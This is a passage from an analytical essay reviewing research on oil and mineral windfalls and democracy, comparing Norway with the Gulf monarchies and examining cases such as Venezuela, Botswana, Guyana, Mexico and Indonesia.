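Suppose β is 0.9, Ω is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and Θ is 2. The threshold is then just over 10, and the model gives these results:

| Resource income (A) | Spending on survival (B) | Challenger's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 24% |
| 30 | 13.5 | 13% |
| 40 | 18.2 | 8% |

Raising resource income from 5 to 10 units changes nothing. The next 10 units halve the challenger's chance, and later increases have smaller and smaller effects. So a small windfall should not affect a democracy, but one large enough to push the country past the threshold would end its democracy. A small windfall should make a mild autocracy much harsher and change a harsh one very little.

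Taken literally, the model implies that countries with a lot of oil will be autocracies. Caselli and Tesei suggest that Norway may be an exception because its threshold is higher. If Norwegians are less deferential to people in power, spending to stay in power is less effective there, so δ is lower. If high office brings more duties than privileges, Θ is lower. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the threshold in the example from about 10 to about 22, so a country with a resource income of 20 stays democratic.

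The model does not include the order of events. A long history of checks could be one reason for a low δ, but so could geography, pressure from abroad or a constitution adopted the year before the windfall. The model can therefore explain Norway's democracy whether or not the order of events contributed to it.

### When export prices rise

To test the model, Caselli and Tesei identified each country's main export and treated a rise in its world price as a windfall. Oil was the main export of 30 countries, including Norway and five of the six Gulf monarchies, and coffee was the main export of 11. Few countries can move a world price on their own, so the exporting country's politics are unlikely to have caused a price rise.

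One study, covering 1962 to 2009, compared average price growth over three years with the change in a country's Polity2 score the following year. It allowed for each country's own trend and for worldwide changes from year to year. It counted countries with negative scores as autocracies.

| | Change in Polity2 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | −0.25 | −0.58 to 0.08 |
| Democracies | 0.12 | −0.25 to 0.49 |
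| Autocracies | −0.33 | −0.68 to 0.02 |

These figures are for a price that grows by 100 percent a year. Average growth was about 8 percent, so the usual effect within a year was tiny.

The results for autocracies became clearer when Caselli and Tesei accounted for how autocratic each one already was. They estimate that a 10 percent price rise lowers the score by a total of 1.65 points over many years in a country that starts at −2, but by only 0.8 points in one that starts at −6. In the average autocracy, the score falls by about 0.04 points in the first year.

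Kazakhstan is one of their examples. The oil price rose by an average of 27 percent a year in the three years before 2002. President Nursultan Nazarbayev then brought in a law that made it harder for parties to keep their legal status, and the number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8. Kazakhstan's score dropped from −4 to −6.

Harsh autocracies seem not to respond, and probably not only because a country at −10 cannot fall any further. The difference between mild and harsh autocracies remained when Caselli and Tesei left out all scores at the ends of the scale. Among the 30 oil exporters, autocracies still tended to become harsher, but the difference between mild and harsh ones was small enough that it could be due to chance.

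Caselli and Tesei did not detect an effect of windfalls in democracies, but they could not rule one out, because the range for democracies includes falls nearly as large as the central estimate for autocracies.

The study also tests the claim about order only indirectly. It classed each country by its score at the start of the three-year price change, not by its institutions before it had the resource, so a democracy that arose decades after the first oil exports counts the same as Norway. A price rise also only adds to income the government already has, which is a much smaller change than Kuwait's move from pearls to oil.

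### Comparing a country with its synthetic double

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied one country at a time with a method called synthetic control. For instance, they estimated how democratic Brazil would have been without its oil by finding a weighted average of countries without large discoveries that resembled Brazil before its discovery in democracy, income, education, trade and several other respects. The best match was 83 percent Portugal and 15 percent Democratic Republic of the Congo, with small weights on two other countries. If Brazil and this "synthetic Brazil" have similar democracy scores before the discovery and different scores after it, the later gap is the estimated effect.

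A gap could arise by chance, so they ran the same calculation on the countries that had not experienced the event, as if each of them had. If many of those countries show a gap as large as Brazil's, Brazil's gap is weak evidence that the event had an effect.

Masi and Ricciuti studied how democracy changes after a country's oil discoveries peak and it begins to find less and less new oil. They reasoned that a ruler who expects the supply to shrink will try harder to keep rivals away from what is left. They had suitable data for 15 developing countries that reached this peak after 1970, but dropped Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand because no combination of other countries matched them well. On average, the remaining 12 were 8 percent less democratic after the peak than their synthetic doubles.

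The table gives the results about 20 years after the peak, except for Kazakhstan, which peaked only in 2000. The first column uses a version of Polity2 that runs from 0 to 1, and the others use the normal scale.

| | Democracy before the peak (0 to 1) | Polity2 about 20 years later | Synthetic double |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.95 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Colombia | 0.91 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Mexico | 0.20 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
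| Sudan | 0.18 | −7.0 | 4.1 |
| Viet Nam | 0.13 | −7.0 | 5.1 |
| Cameroon | 0.13 | −4.0 | 4.6 |
| Republic of the Congo | 0.13 | −4.6 | 0.5 |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Chad | 0.07 | −3.2 | 1.4 |
| Tunisia | 0.06 | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| Gabon | 0.05 | −4.0 | −7.9 |

Masi and Ricciuti found no significant effect in India or Colombia, the only countries that scored above 0.9 before the peak. They conclude that a high level of democracy protects a country. Most of the others did worse than their doubles. An exception was Gabon, where strikes and demonstrations in 1990 forced the president to allow other parties.

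This is thin evidence for a general rule. The next most democratic country, Kazakhstan, scored only 0.32, so the study cannot show how much democracy is enough. India and Colombia also ended up below their doubles, and Colombia's gap of 2.3 points is about the same as Mexico's. Mexico's gap was not significant after the first few years either, and Brazil's had closed within about 15 years. The two democracies were therefore not the only countries with a null result.

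India's double is also odd, since it is 52 percent Japan and 43 percent Costa Rica and has an average income more than five times India's. It closely matches India's democracy score but is a poor guide to what India would have been like without oil.

Oil booms damaged local elections in Colombia even though it was an established democracy, and national scores miss some of this damage. Carreri and Dube, in *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power and How?*, found that when the oil price rose, politicians linked to right-wing paramilitary groups won office more often in the municipalities that produced oil. Paramilitary violence also increased there, and fewer candidates ran.

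Masi and Ricciuti's sample did not include Norway, Britain or any Gulf monarchy. A high democracy score before the peak of discoveries also does not mean that democracy came before oil. India was producing some oil long before independence in 1947, and Colombia has produced it since the 1920s. Masi and Ricciuti repeated the analysis using the first giant discovery as the event, and the results changed little. However, they had data for only six countries, and India was the only established democracy among them.

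### Countries that started without oil

Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, chose countries that suit the claim about order better. They produced less than one barrel of oil or gas per person in 1950 and later more than ten a year for a sustained period. Sixteen countries qualified, and he added Botswana, which became rich in diamonds. Five of the 17 were wealthy democracies: Norway, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

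All five countries had the highest possible democracy score before the windfall and kept it throughout. The order claim predicts this, but rich democracies without oil generally kept their top scores too. Smith left the five out of his democracy test because their scores could not rise, while many other countries' scores were rising.

Three more countries had no scores from before their windfall, which left nine. After production began, those nine scored on average 1.4 points lower than he would have expected without the resource, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Eight of the newly rich countries in Africa and the Middle East were autocracies in 1970, and none was a democracy in 2008. Of 32 autocracies in the same regions that stayed poor in resources, 16 had become democracies by then.

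If resources made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Neighbouring countries often change together, so the true chance is probably higher.

On average, the newly rich autocracies stayed about as autocratic as before, while many others democratised in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Smith found that people in newly rich countries outside the OECD averaged 0.89 more years of schooling than they would have had otherwise. Like the Gulf states, these countries tended to spend part of the windfall on their people without giving them more control over it.

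Kevin Tsui's 2011 study of oil discoveries covered more countries and gave similar results. *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus* (Bergougui and Murshed, 2020) reports his finding that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Kuwait has, significantly reduces a country's chances of becoming more democratic for three decades. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent, 2016) reports that the effect depended on how democratic a country was at the start. Over about forty years, initially undemocratic countries with major early discoveries ended up about 10 percentage points below the trend of those without. Discoveries made no difference in countries that were already at least somewhat democratic.

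This approach tests whether the order matters more directly than a study of price changes does, because it compares countries by how democratic they were at the start. Its weakness is that companies choose where to look for oil. If they prefer countries with stable governments and secure contracts, discoveries are partly a result of politics as well as a cause.

### Does oil harm democracy at all?

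All these studies look for countries in which oil does less harm than usual, but some researchers doubt that oil usually does any harm. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published an analysis of data going back to 1800 that found no sign that reliance on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) summarises the results of a study that followed each country over time, to avoid comparing countries as different as Norway and Venezuela. Of the 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

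Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They object that a country's own history cannot show what would have happened without oil. Most oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so faster, so the oil states' gains do not necessarily mean that oil helped them.

Andersen and Ross also argue that most of those two centuries are uninformative. No country produced even $100 of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from about half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

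Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500.

Andersen and Ross then used Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. The effect became negative in the later period, though its size depends a good deal on the year they chose for the change. In a simpler version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers democracy over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Even the larger figure is small compared with the difference between Norway and the Gulf states. But Andersen and Ross think all these figures are too low, because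 they average autocracies together with democracies, and other studies suggest that oil does not harm democracies.

They say they cannot prove nationalisation was the reason. If it was, the important date is when a government gained control of the oil money, rather than when someone found the oil. Kuwait's elected assembly would then predate its main windfall, because the state took over the oil industry only in the mid-1970s.

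Blanco and colleagues dispute even the claim that oil became harmful after 1980. They studied 61 oil-producing countries from 1974 to 2008 and let the effect of oil differ from country to country. They found no reliable long-run effect on Polity scores, civil liberties or political rights.

However, they left out Norway, Britain and the United States because these were already fully democratic. Their test of Polity scores also left out Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose scores never changed, so it cannot compare Norway with those Gulf states. It also omits the countries where oil may have had its greatest effect, since we would expect an autocracy not to loosen at all in 35 years if oil money keeps rulers in place.

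Blanco and colleagues also describe a 2014 review by Anar Ahmadov that combined the results of 29 studies. Overall, oil had a small negative effect on democracy. The effect was somewhat stronger in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America it was positive.

Oil has probably helped autocracies survive since about 1980, but the effect seems to be modest on average and to vary by region. A study that averages over the whole world and two centuries can easily miss it.

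### When the oil declines

If oil money keeps autocrats in power, they should become weaker as the money runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this on 36 countries where oil production peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years.

Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic than at the peak. That count exaggerates the effect of declining oil, because much of the world was becoming more democratic in the same decades. So Andersen and colleagues also compared each country with the general trend among the 36. Countries followed that trend before the peak, but fifteen years after it they were about 9 percentage points above the trend on the V-Dem polyarchy index.

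Countries that passed their peak after 1980 gained about 13 points. Those that peaked earlier gained about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the argument about nationalisation. Among the later group, the six larger producers gained about 20 points and the smaller ones about 14, but with so few large producers the difference could be chance.

Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percent of national income after ten years. Pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive over the first six or seven years. State violence stayed the same for about a decade and then dropped sharply. This sequence suggests that rulers with less money were unable or unwilling to crush the protests.

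The 9-point increase is relative to other oil producers. The group that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind countries that had no oil until the peak, then more or less stopped losing ground, but remained much less democratic. Something else that happened at the time of each peak could also explain the change, but Andersen and colleagues find this less plausible than the well-documented ways in which oil money helps autocrats.

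This supports the idea that a windfall makes checks harder to build while it lasts, a step in the order claim that the theories left open. It also suggests that the harm is partly reversible. A country that got its oil before it had a parliament may still get a working one, but perhaps only after the oil money shrinks.

### Measuring institutions before the oil

*The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2019) comes closest to testing whether it matters if democratic institutions come before or after a windfall. It compares oil production with democracy from 1966 to 2008, then divides the countries by how far other institutions had constrained the executive between 1950 and 1965.

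Because companies choose where to look for oil, Cassidy used geology to study oil's effect on democracy. Oil forms in sedimentary basins, where layers of organic material were buried over millions of years. One kind of basin, which forms where two continents collide, predicts oil production particularly well. A government cannot change how much of its territory lies over these basins. If countries with more basin area are less democratic, and the basins affect politics only through oil, then oil is the likely cause.

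Across all countries, Cassidy found that a one-standard-deviation increase in oil production (roughly 70-fold) lowered the democracy score for 2008 by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a check, he looked at earlier periods, when hardly any country produced much oil. Before 1940, countries with a lot of the type of rock in which oil is found were no less democratic than others.

When he divided the countries by how constrained their executives had been in 1950–65, the harm to democracy was concentrated in those with weak constraints. The same countries gained the most income from oil. This resembles the pattern in the Gulf, where oil made countries richer but did not lead to power-sharing.

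Cassidy calls this evidence "suggestive rather than causal". Geology can explain which countries have oil, but not which had a strong parliament in 1950. Countries with firm constraints then also differed in other ways, any of which might have protected them. The overall result also has a weakness, because the right rock is especially common in the Middle East. When Cassidy controlled for the Muslim share of each country's population in 1950, the estimated harm to democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

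Cassidy's measure of constraints covers 1950–65, before the price rises and nationalisations of the 1970s. But Venezuela, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were already exporting oil in 1950, so their constraints in that period may have been a result of oil.

Bergougui and Murshed also found that institutions make a difference, using V-Dem data on 95 developing countries from 1932 to 2014. Oil wealth was associated with less democracy overall, but the relationship varied with the strength of the rule of law. Their sample excludes Norway because it covers only developing countries, and a country with a strong rule of law during an oil boom may not have had it before the boom.

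### The weak and strong forms of the order claim

The weak form, in which early checks only make power-sharing more likely, predicts that a windfall widens the gap in democracy between countries with and without such checks. Cassidy's division of countries tests this prediction and Tsui's study nearly does, and both found results that match it. Caselli and Tesei's results for price changes also tend to support it.

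These studies cover many of the same countries in the same decades, so their results are not three independent confirmations. The harder problem is that most countries with strong checks in the 1950s and 1960s were also rich and had capable governments. Few poor democracies later received a very large windfall, so there is little to compare. The weak form is probably true, but nobody has measured how much of the protection came from having checks first and how much from being wealthy and well run.

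There is fairly good reason to think that oil money delays democracy in countries that don't already have it. There is much less evidence on how well democratic checks that predate the oil withstand it, because most of that evidence comes from studies that failed to detect harm in democracies. Those studies don't show that the effect is zero, especially when the margin of error is as wide as Caselli and Tesei's.

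These studies estimate averages and tendencies, so none of them could establish the strong form of the argument, in which the order of democracy and windfall decides the outcome. Some individual results count against it. Brazil, like Mexico, was an autocracy when its oil discoveries peaked in the 1970s and became a democracy while still producing oil, though Brazil's windfall may have been too small to count.

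Hardly any of the democracies in these studies received as large a windfall, relative to the rest of the economy, as Kuwait or Qatar did. In Caselli and Tesei's model, a democracy is safe only if the windfall stays below a threshold, and their data on price changes cannot show what that threshold is.

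## Do other countries fit the pattern?

### Neighbours with less oil

Averages across many countries leave out the events that made each one democratic or kept it from becoming so. Comparing Norway and the Gulf monarchies with neighbours that had similar institutions and less oil is a simple way to take those events into account.

Sweden is the closest match for Norway. Its governments have needed the support of parliament since 1917, women first voted in a national election in 1921, and it has almost no oil. Denmark is a weaker comparison, because it has pumped oil and gas from its part of the North Sea since 1972. All three countries were full democracies in 1969 and still are. Oil did change Norway's income. In 1970 the average Norwegian was somewhat poorer than the average Swede, but output per person in Norway is now about 50% higher than in Sweden.

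Oil did not give Norway an unusually large state payroll either. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, notes that the public sector employs a smaller share of workers in Norway than in Denmark. So Norway would very probably be a democracy today with or without oil. The comparison can't show how a younger or poorer democracy would have coped with the same money.

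Jordan and Morocco are monarchies with elected parliaments and little oil. Both kings appoint the prime minister and control the army, although since 2011 Morocco's king has had to choose someone from the largest party. The political scientist Nimah Mazaheri says in Tufts Now's *A political scientist examines the region for clues about past political patterns* (2023) that government workers in Jordan are poorly paid and lack the benefits of those in Kuwait or the Emirates. Jordan's monarchy has survived anyway, which suggests that generous benefits are not all that keeps Arab monarchs in power. Mazaheri found that Jordanians' views of democracy became more positive between 2006 and 2019, but he thinks the failed uprisings of the early 2010s discouraged people across the region from demanding it.

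One reply is that Jordan has also lived on oil money, indirectly, through transfers from the oil states. The Belfer Center, like Malik, counts foreign aid as a rent. *Rents, Reforms and Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (Schlumberger, 2006) describes how the oil states cut their transfers to poorer Arab countries when their own revenue fell. Jordan held no general election between 1967 and 1989. In April 1989 the government, short of money, raised fuel prices, and riots followed. King Hussein allowed an election that November. This is roughly what rentier theory predicts when the money runs short, but the king kept his powers and Jordan has remained a monarchy.

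Oil has not always kept monarchs in power. Army officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969, eight years after the country's first oil exports, and a revolution removed the Shah of Iran in 1979, when oil prices were high. Neither country became a democracy. Some monarchs in the region have also survived without oil, so oil is at most part of the reason the Gulf dynasties are still in power.

### What would the Gulf states have been without oil?

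Researchers often judge the effect of oil on democracy by comparing an oil state with a country of similar income. Michael Herb objected in 2005 that the oil state would not have had that income without the oil. According to Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2007), he calculated how much poorer each country would have been without its resources, then estimated how democratic it would have been at that lower income.

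Suppose a country scores 3 out of 10 for democracy and has an income of $40,000 per person, but would have had only $5,000 without oil. If countries with incomes of $5,000 usually score 4, oil lowered its score by 1 point. Comparing it with countries that have incomes of $40,000, which usually score 9, would make the reduction appear to be 6 points. Herb's abstract, reprinted in Emirates Economist's *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?* (2005), reports no consistent support for a net negative effect. A country's level of democracy depended much more on how democratic the countries around it were. That result is hard to interpret for the Gulf because most of the surrounding countries also have oil or receive aid from those that do.

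Ross (2014), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad approached the same problem differently and concluded that the net effect still harmed democracy. He adds that the answer depends on how much richer oil has made each country. Saudi Arabia is plainly far richer than it would be without oil, but it is not obvious that Nigeria is.

In the small Gulf states, almost the whole economy developed after oil. Paul Stevens, writing for the Baker Institute (2020), argues that these countries had virtually nothing foreign oil companies could damage when they arrived, and that it is unrealistic to claim they would have been better off without hydrocarbons.

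Without oil, some oil-rich countries might not exist as separate states. In Changing Global Orders' *Late to the Party?*, the political scientist Naosuke Mukoyama explains that departing colonial powers tried to merge small territories into federations. A territory could refuse if it already produced oil and the colonial power had protected its ruler instead of replacing him. Oil gave the ruler a reason not to share with his neighbours and made Britain more willing to accommodate him. Mukoyama's book *Fueling Sovereignty* applies this to nine Gulf sheikhdoms that negotiated over a federation between 1968 and 1971. Six joined Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates, while Qatar and Bahrain, which had developed their oil early, became independent on their own. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* makes a similar case about Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on Borneo.

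This distorts studies that count countries. Suppose there are ten equally autocratic sheikhdoms, two of them with oil. The two with oil become independent states and the other eight merge into one. A researcher who later counts the autocracies finds that two of the three, or 67 percent, have oil, compared with 20 percent of the original ten. Autocracy now looks closely linked to oil, although oil made none of the ten less democratic. Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that this happened on the Arabian Peninsula but not elsewhere. Once they correct for it, the effect of oil on the survival of autocracies is negligible.

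If they are right, the likely alternative to today's Qatar was a province of some larger monarchy, not a democratic Qatar. That weakens the Gulf half of the comparison with Norway, but it doesn't show that oil is harmless. Saudi Arabia was a unified kingdom before it exported any oil, and its rulers have used oil revenue to keep power.

### Herb's case against averages

In his later, more general criticism, Herb says he thinks the effects of oil depend so heavily on circumstances that an average effect means little. He also objects to measuring oil wealth as a share of the economy. Two countries might each earn $1,000 per person from oil, while one earns another $1,000 from everything else and the other earns $19,000. Oil would make up 50 percent of the first economy and 5 percent of the second, so the measure mostly reflects poverty.

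A statistical model can easily handle one condition, such as whether a country had strong institutions before its oil, but five yes-or-no conditions divide countries into 32 groups. Andersen and Ross count 49 countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person in 2006, fewer than two per group. Herb remarks that regressions might work better if there were a few thousand countries as rich in oil as Kuwait.

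Herb points to a study by Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave of seven countries that came to depend on oil income after the price rise of 1973. They compared each country with a synthetic control, an estimate of how it would have developed without that income, and found that oil hindered democracy in Algeria as the theory describes. The results for Ecuador and Nigeria were much less clear, and countries in similar positions reacted differently to the same shock. Herb would rather study single countries closely, work out how oil affected each one, and then look for the same process elsewhere.

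Ross replies that hardly anyone believes oil harms every country equally, and that estimating the average effect and explaining the exceptions are parts of the same research. He also answers the worry that autocracy leads to oil production rather than the reverse. Mining companies prefer stable democracies, where foreign investment in mining per square kilometre is about ten times higher than in developing and former Soviet countries. Autocracies therefore tend to find less of their oil, which should make the link between oil and autocracy look weaker than it is. Ross also cites Joseph Wright and colleagues, who found that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

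Both sides have a point. The average risk is still of some use to a government that has just found oil, because it does not know which of Herb's many processes will apply to it. But finding out whether early checks protected a particular country requires studying that country's history.

### Venezuela

Venezuela was one of the world's leading oil exporters by the late 1920s, under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez. It held its first presidential election with universal suffrage in 1947, and the army overthrew the winner the next year. The dictatorship of Marcos Pérez Jiménez followed and fell in January 1958. That October the three main non-communist parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo, promising to accept the result of the coming election and to share cabinet posts whoever won. In 1969 the governing party handed the presidency to an opponent who had beaten it by about 33,000 votes.

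Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1986 that oil revenue paid for Venezuela's democracy. In Herb's summary of her account, oil ruined traditional agriculture, so landowners moved to the cities and lost their political power in the countryside. Oil also created a large middle class but a smaller working class. Thad Dunning later added that the rich have less to fear from poor voters when the government can pay for social spending from oil instead of taxing private wealth. He argued that this makes democracy easier to establish in very unequal countries, which is why oil seemed to help it in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which uses data to 2005, reports that Latin America's oil-rich states were more democratic on average than their neighbours.

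Oil may not have been essential to Venezuela's power-sharing pact. Haber and Menaldo suggest Colombia as a picture of Venezuela without oil, since the two were a single country until 1830 and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. They say Colombia found none until 1977, but it had produced some since the 1920s, though far less than Venezuela. Colombia did not depend on oil, yet its two main parties also made a pact to share power after a dictator fell. Their first joint government took office in August 1958, the same year that Venezuela reached much the same arrangement.

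Venezuela's checks on presidential power still worked at least some of the time after the oil price rises of the 1970s. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of President Carlos Andrés Pérez for misusing a secret fund, and the Senate suspended him from office. By then incomes had been falling for more than a decade, and many voters had given up on the old parties. Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote.

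Chávez began by replacing the constitution. In 1999 voters elected an assembly to write a new one, and an electoral system that favoured the largest group gave his supporters more than 90 percent of the seats. The assembly took over most of congress's work and set up a commission to dismiss judges. The new constitution abolished the senate, lengthened the presidential term and allowed immediate re-election. After an oil industry strike in 2002 and 2003, the government fired about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. In 2004 the government's majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. In 2009 voters abolished presidential term limits in a referendum.

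The price of Venezuelan oil rose from about $16 a barrel in 1999 to about $100 in 2012. Much of the extra money bypassed the ordinary budget. Fonden, a development fund Chávez created in 2005, had received around $100 billion by 2012 and spent it with little oversight from the legislature. Kurt Weyland, whom Herb also cites, argues that resource income let governments in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia attack market policies directly, while countries with less of it, such as Brazil, Uruguay and Chile, had to work within those policies. But the boom can't explain everything, because Chávez won office when oil was close to $10 a barrel, and the assembly dismantled congress and the old court before prices had risen very far.

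Colombia's president from 2002 to 2010, Álvaro Uribe, was also popular and wanted a third term. The Constitutional Court ruled in February 2010 that he could not hold a referendum on it, and he left office that August. Oil money is one plausible reason Venezuela turned out differently, but Colombia's court, unlike Venezuela's, had also kept its independence.

Venezuela's later rulers kept power after the oil money had gone. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature in 2015, but the supreme court blocked most of what it tried to do. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner of an election without publishing detailed results, while the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed him losing heavily. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president took over.

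Venezuela had no working checks before its oil and still shared power for about forty years, which refutes the strong form of the order claim unless one stretches the meaning of "power". The collapse after 1999 does not count against the claim, because the checks came about forty years after the oil. It could even be mild support for the weak form, since checks that depended on oil revenue from the start may have been weaker. The collapse does show that four decades of competitive elections were not enough to protect a parliament and a court.

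### Young democracies that found oil or diamonds

Norway was already an old and fairly rich democracy when it found oil. Four other countries found a resource either soon after they began holding free elections or while they were still poor.

| | First free elections | Discovery | Production begins | Later changes of government by election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 1965 | 1967 | 1971 | 2024 |
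| Timor-Leste | 2001 | 1995 | 2004 | 2007, 2018, 2023 |
| Ghana | 1992 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016, 2024 |
| Guyana | 1992 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 |

(The dates for Ghana and Guyana are those of their return to competitive elections after authoritarian rule.)

Botswana was among the poorest countries when it became independent from Britain in 1966, with about 12 kilometres of paved road. It had courts, a parliament elected the year before, and a tradition of village assemblies where people could criticise their chief. De Beers found diamonds at Orapa the following year. Parliament gave mineral rights to the state in 1967, so the president's tribe could not keep the income from diamonds on its land. The government later took a half share in the mining company, and in the 1990s it started a savings fund.

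Botswana was an incomplete test for 58 years because the same party won every election. In October 2024 that party won only 4 of the 61 elected seats, and the president conceded within days. Diamond sales had dropped by nearly half that year, so voters removed their government when it had less to hand out. In 2025 the new government was also short of money and declared a public health emergency over medicine shortages. Dunning includes Botswana among his cases of oil or minerals helping democracy, but Herb finds that part of the argument less convincing than the chapters on Latin America.

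Indonesia occupied Timor-Leste when companies found the Bayu-Undan gas field in 1995, so the country had no checks of its own. It voted for independence in 1999, adopted a constitution in 2002, and passed a petroleum fund law in 2005, a year after production began. Norwegians helped design the fund. As in Norway, petroleum revenue goes into the fund, and the government can withdraw money only through a budget that parliament approves. The spending guideline is looser than Norway's because it allows 3 percent of the combined value of the fund and the estimated petroleum still in the ground. If each is worth $10 billion, Timor-Leste may spend $600 million, while Norway's rule would allow $300 million.

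Governments have exceeded even that limit in most years since 2009. Bayu-Undan stopped producing in 2025, leaving a fund of about $18 billion that could run out in the 2030s. Timorese voters and protesters can evidently restrain politicians who spend on themselves, but there is much less pressure on politicians to avoid overspending on the public as a whole. In September 2025 students protested in the capital, Dili, against a plan to buy new cars for members of parliament. Parliament cancelled the purchase and then abolished lifetime pensions for former members.

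Ghana had already changed its governing party once by election when explorers found the Jubilee oilfield off its coast in 2007. A law passed in 2011 limits how much oil revenue can go into the budget, puts the rest into two funds, and requires a committee of citizens' groups to publish what happens to the money. Governments still borrowed heavily in expectation of oil revenue. Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign debts in December 2022, and voters voted out the ruling party two years later. In 2025 President John Mahama removed the chief justice after a committee upheld complaints against her, a step the opposition called an attack on the courts. Ghana has kept its elections, but its oil is modest compared with its gold, so its experience is weak evidence of what a large windfall would do.

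Guyana is a better test. It has roughly 800,000 people and was producing about 900,000 barrels of oil a day by the end of 2025, more per person than any other country. ExxonMobil announced its first discovery there in May 2015, the same month that voters removed a party that had governed for 23 years. In December 2018 the new government lost a confidence vote by one vote and spent months disputing whether that was a majority. Oil production began just before the election of March 2020, so control of the state was about to become far more valuable. The government lost that election too, but officials who backed it tried to declare a false result. A recount, court rulings and foreign pressure forced it out five months later.

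Guyana has received only part of the money so far. Under its 2016 contract, the companies can take up to 75 percent of production to cover their costs, and they split the rest equally with the government, which also gets a 2 percent royalty. At the limit, a barrel worth $100 brings the government

2 + (100 − 75)/2 = $14.50.

As the companies recover their costs, the figure will rise towards half. The government has replaced the oil fund law it inherited with one that cut the main oversight committee from 22 members to nine, and has handed out cash grants. President Irfaan Ali won re-election in September 2025, with 36 of 65 seats. European Union observers considered the election well run on the day but tilted towards the incumbent. The main checks have held so far, though most of the windfall is still to come.

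All four countries had competitive elections or were about to hold them when the money started, and all four still have them. This fits the weak form of the order claim. Botswana is the most useful case because it shows that a country didn't have to be rich before its windfall to keep its parliament. But people study these countries partly because they turned out well or are still interesting, so we can't infer from these four cases how often young democracies fail.

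### Mexico and Indonesia

Ross finds that no country with more oil income per person than Mexico has made a lasting move from autocracy to democracy since 1960. Venezuela had more oil income per person, but its dictatorship fell two years before the period he studies.

Mexico produced oil from the start of the twentieth century, and its government took over the industry in 1938. One party, the PRI, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Huge oil discoveries in the 1970s paid for a spending boom that ended in 1982, when the government could no longer service its foreign debt. The government then sold or closed hundreds of state companies, and the PRI lost many of the jobs and contracts it had used to reward supporters. Many Mexicans believed the PRI had stolen the 1988 election. The opposition then pressed for reform, and by 1996 it had secured an electoral authority independent of the government.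 The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

Mexico recently weakened one of the checks on its government without an oil boom. A 2024 constitutional amendment replaced appointed judges with elected ones, and critics expected the ruling party to dominate the new courts. About 13 percent of voters took part in the first judicial election in June 2025. By then, the state oil company was a drain on the budget.

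In Indonesia, oil and gas provided about 70 percent of government revenue in 1981, under the military ruler Suharto. He stayed in power when the price fell in the 1980s. The political scientist Benjamin Smith's explanation is, in effect, that the order of events matters in dictatorships. As Ross summarises it, an oil boom makes an authoritarian regime more stable if the regime already has a strong party or coalition when the boom arrives. A ruler who gets the money first has less need to build one. Suharto had built his coalition before 1973, while the Shah of Iran had not built one and fell in the middle of a boom.

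The Asian financial crisis brought Suharto down. The currency lost most of its value in 1997 and 1998, and in May 1998 the government raised the price of petrol by about 70 percent. Riots broke out, soldiers shot students at a protest in Jakarta, ministers deserted him, and he resigned on 21 May. Free elections followed in 1999. By then Indonesia relied on oil for well under a third of its revenue, and it soon became a net importer of oil.

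In both countries, democracy came after the oil money had shrunk or failed to save the government from a crisis. This matches what Andersen and colleagues found for declining producers. The strong form could still be defended on the grounds that neither country shared power at the height of its windfall, but that defense does not work for Venezuela.

### Windfalls inside democracies

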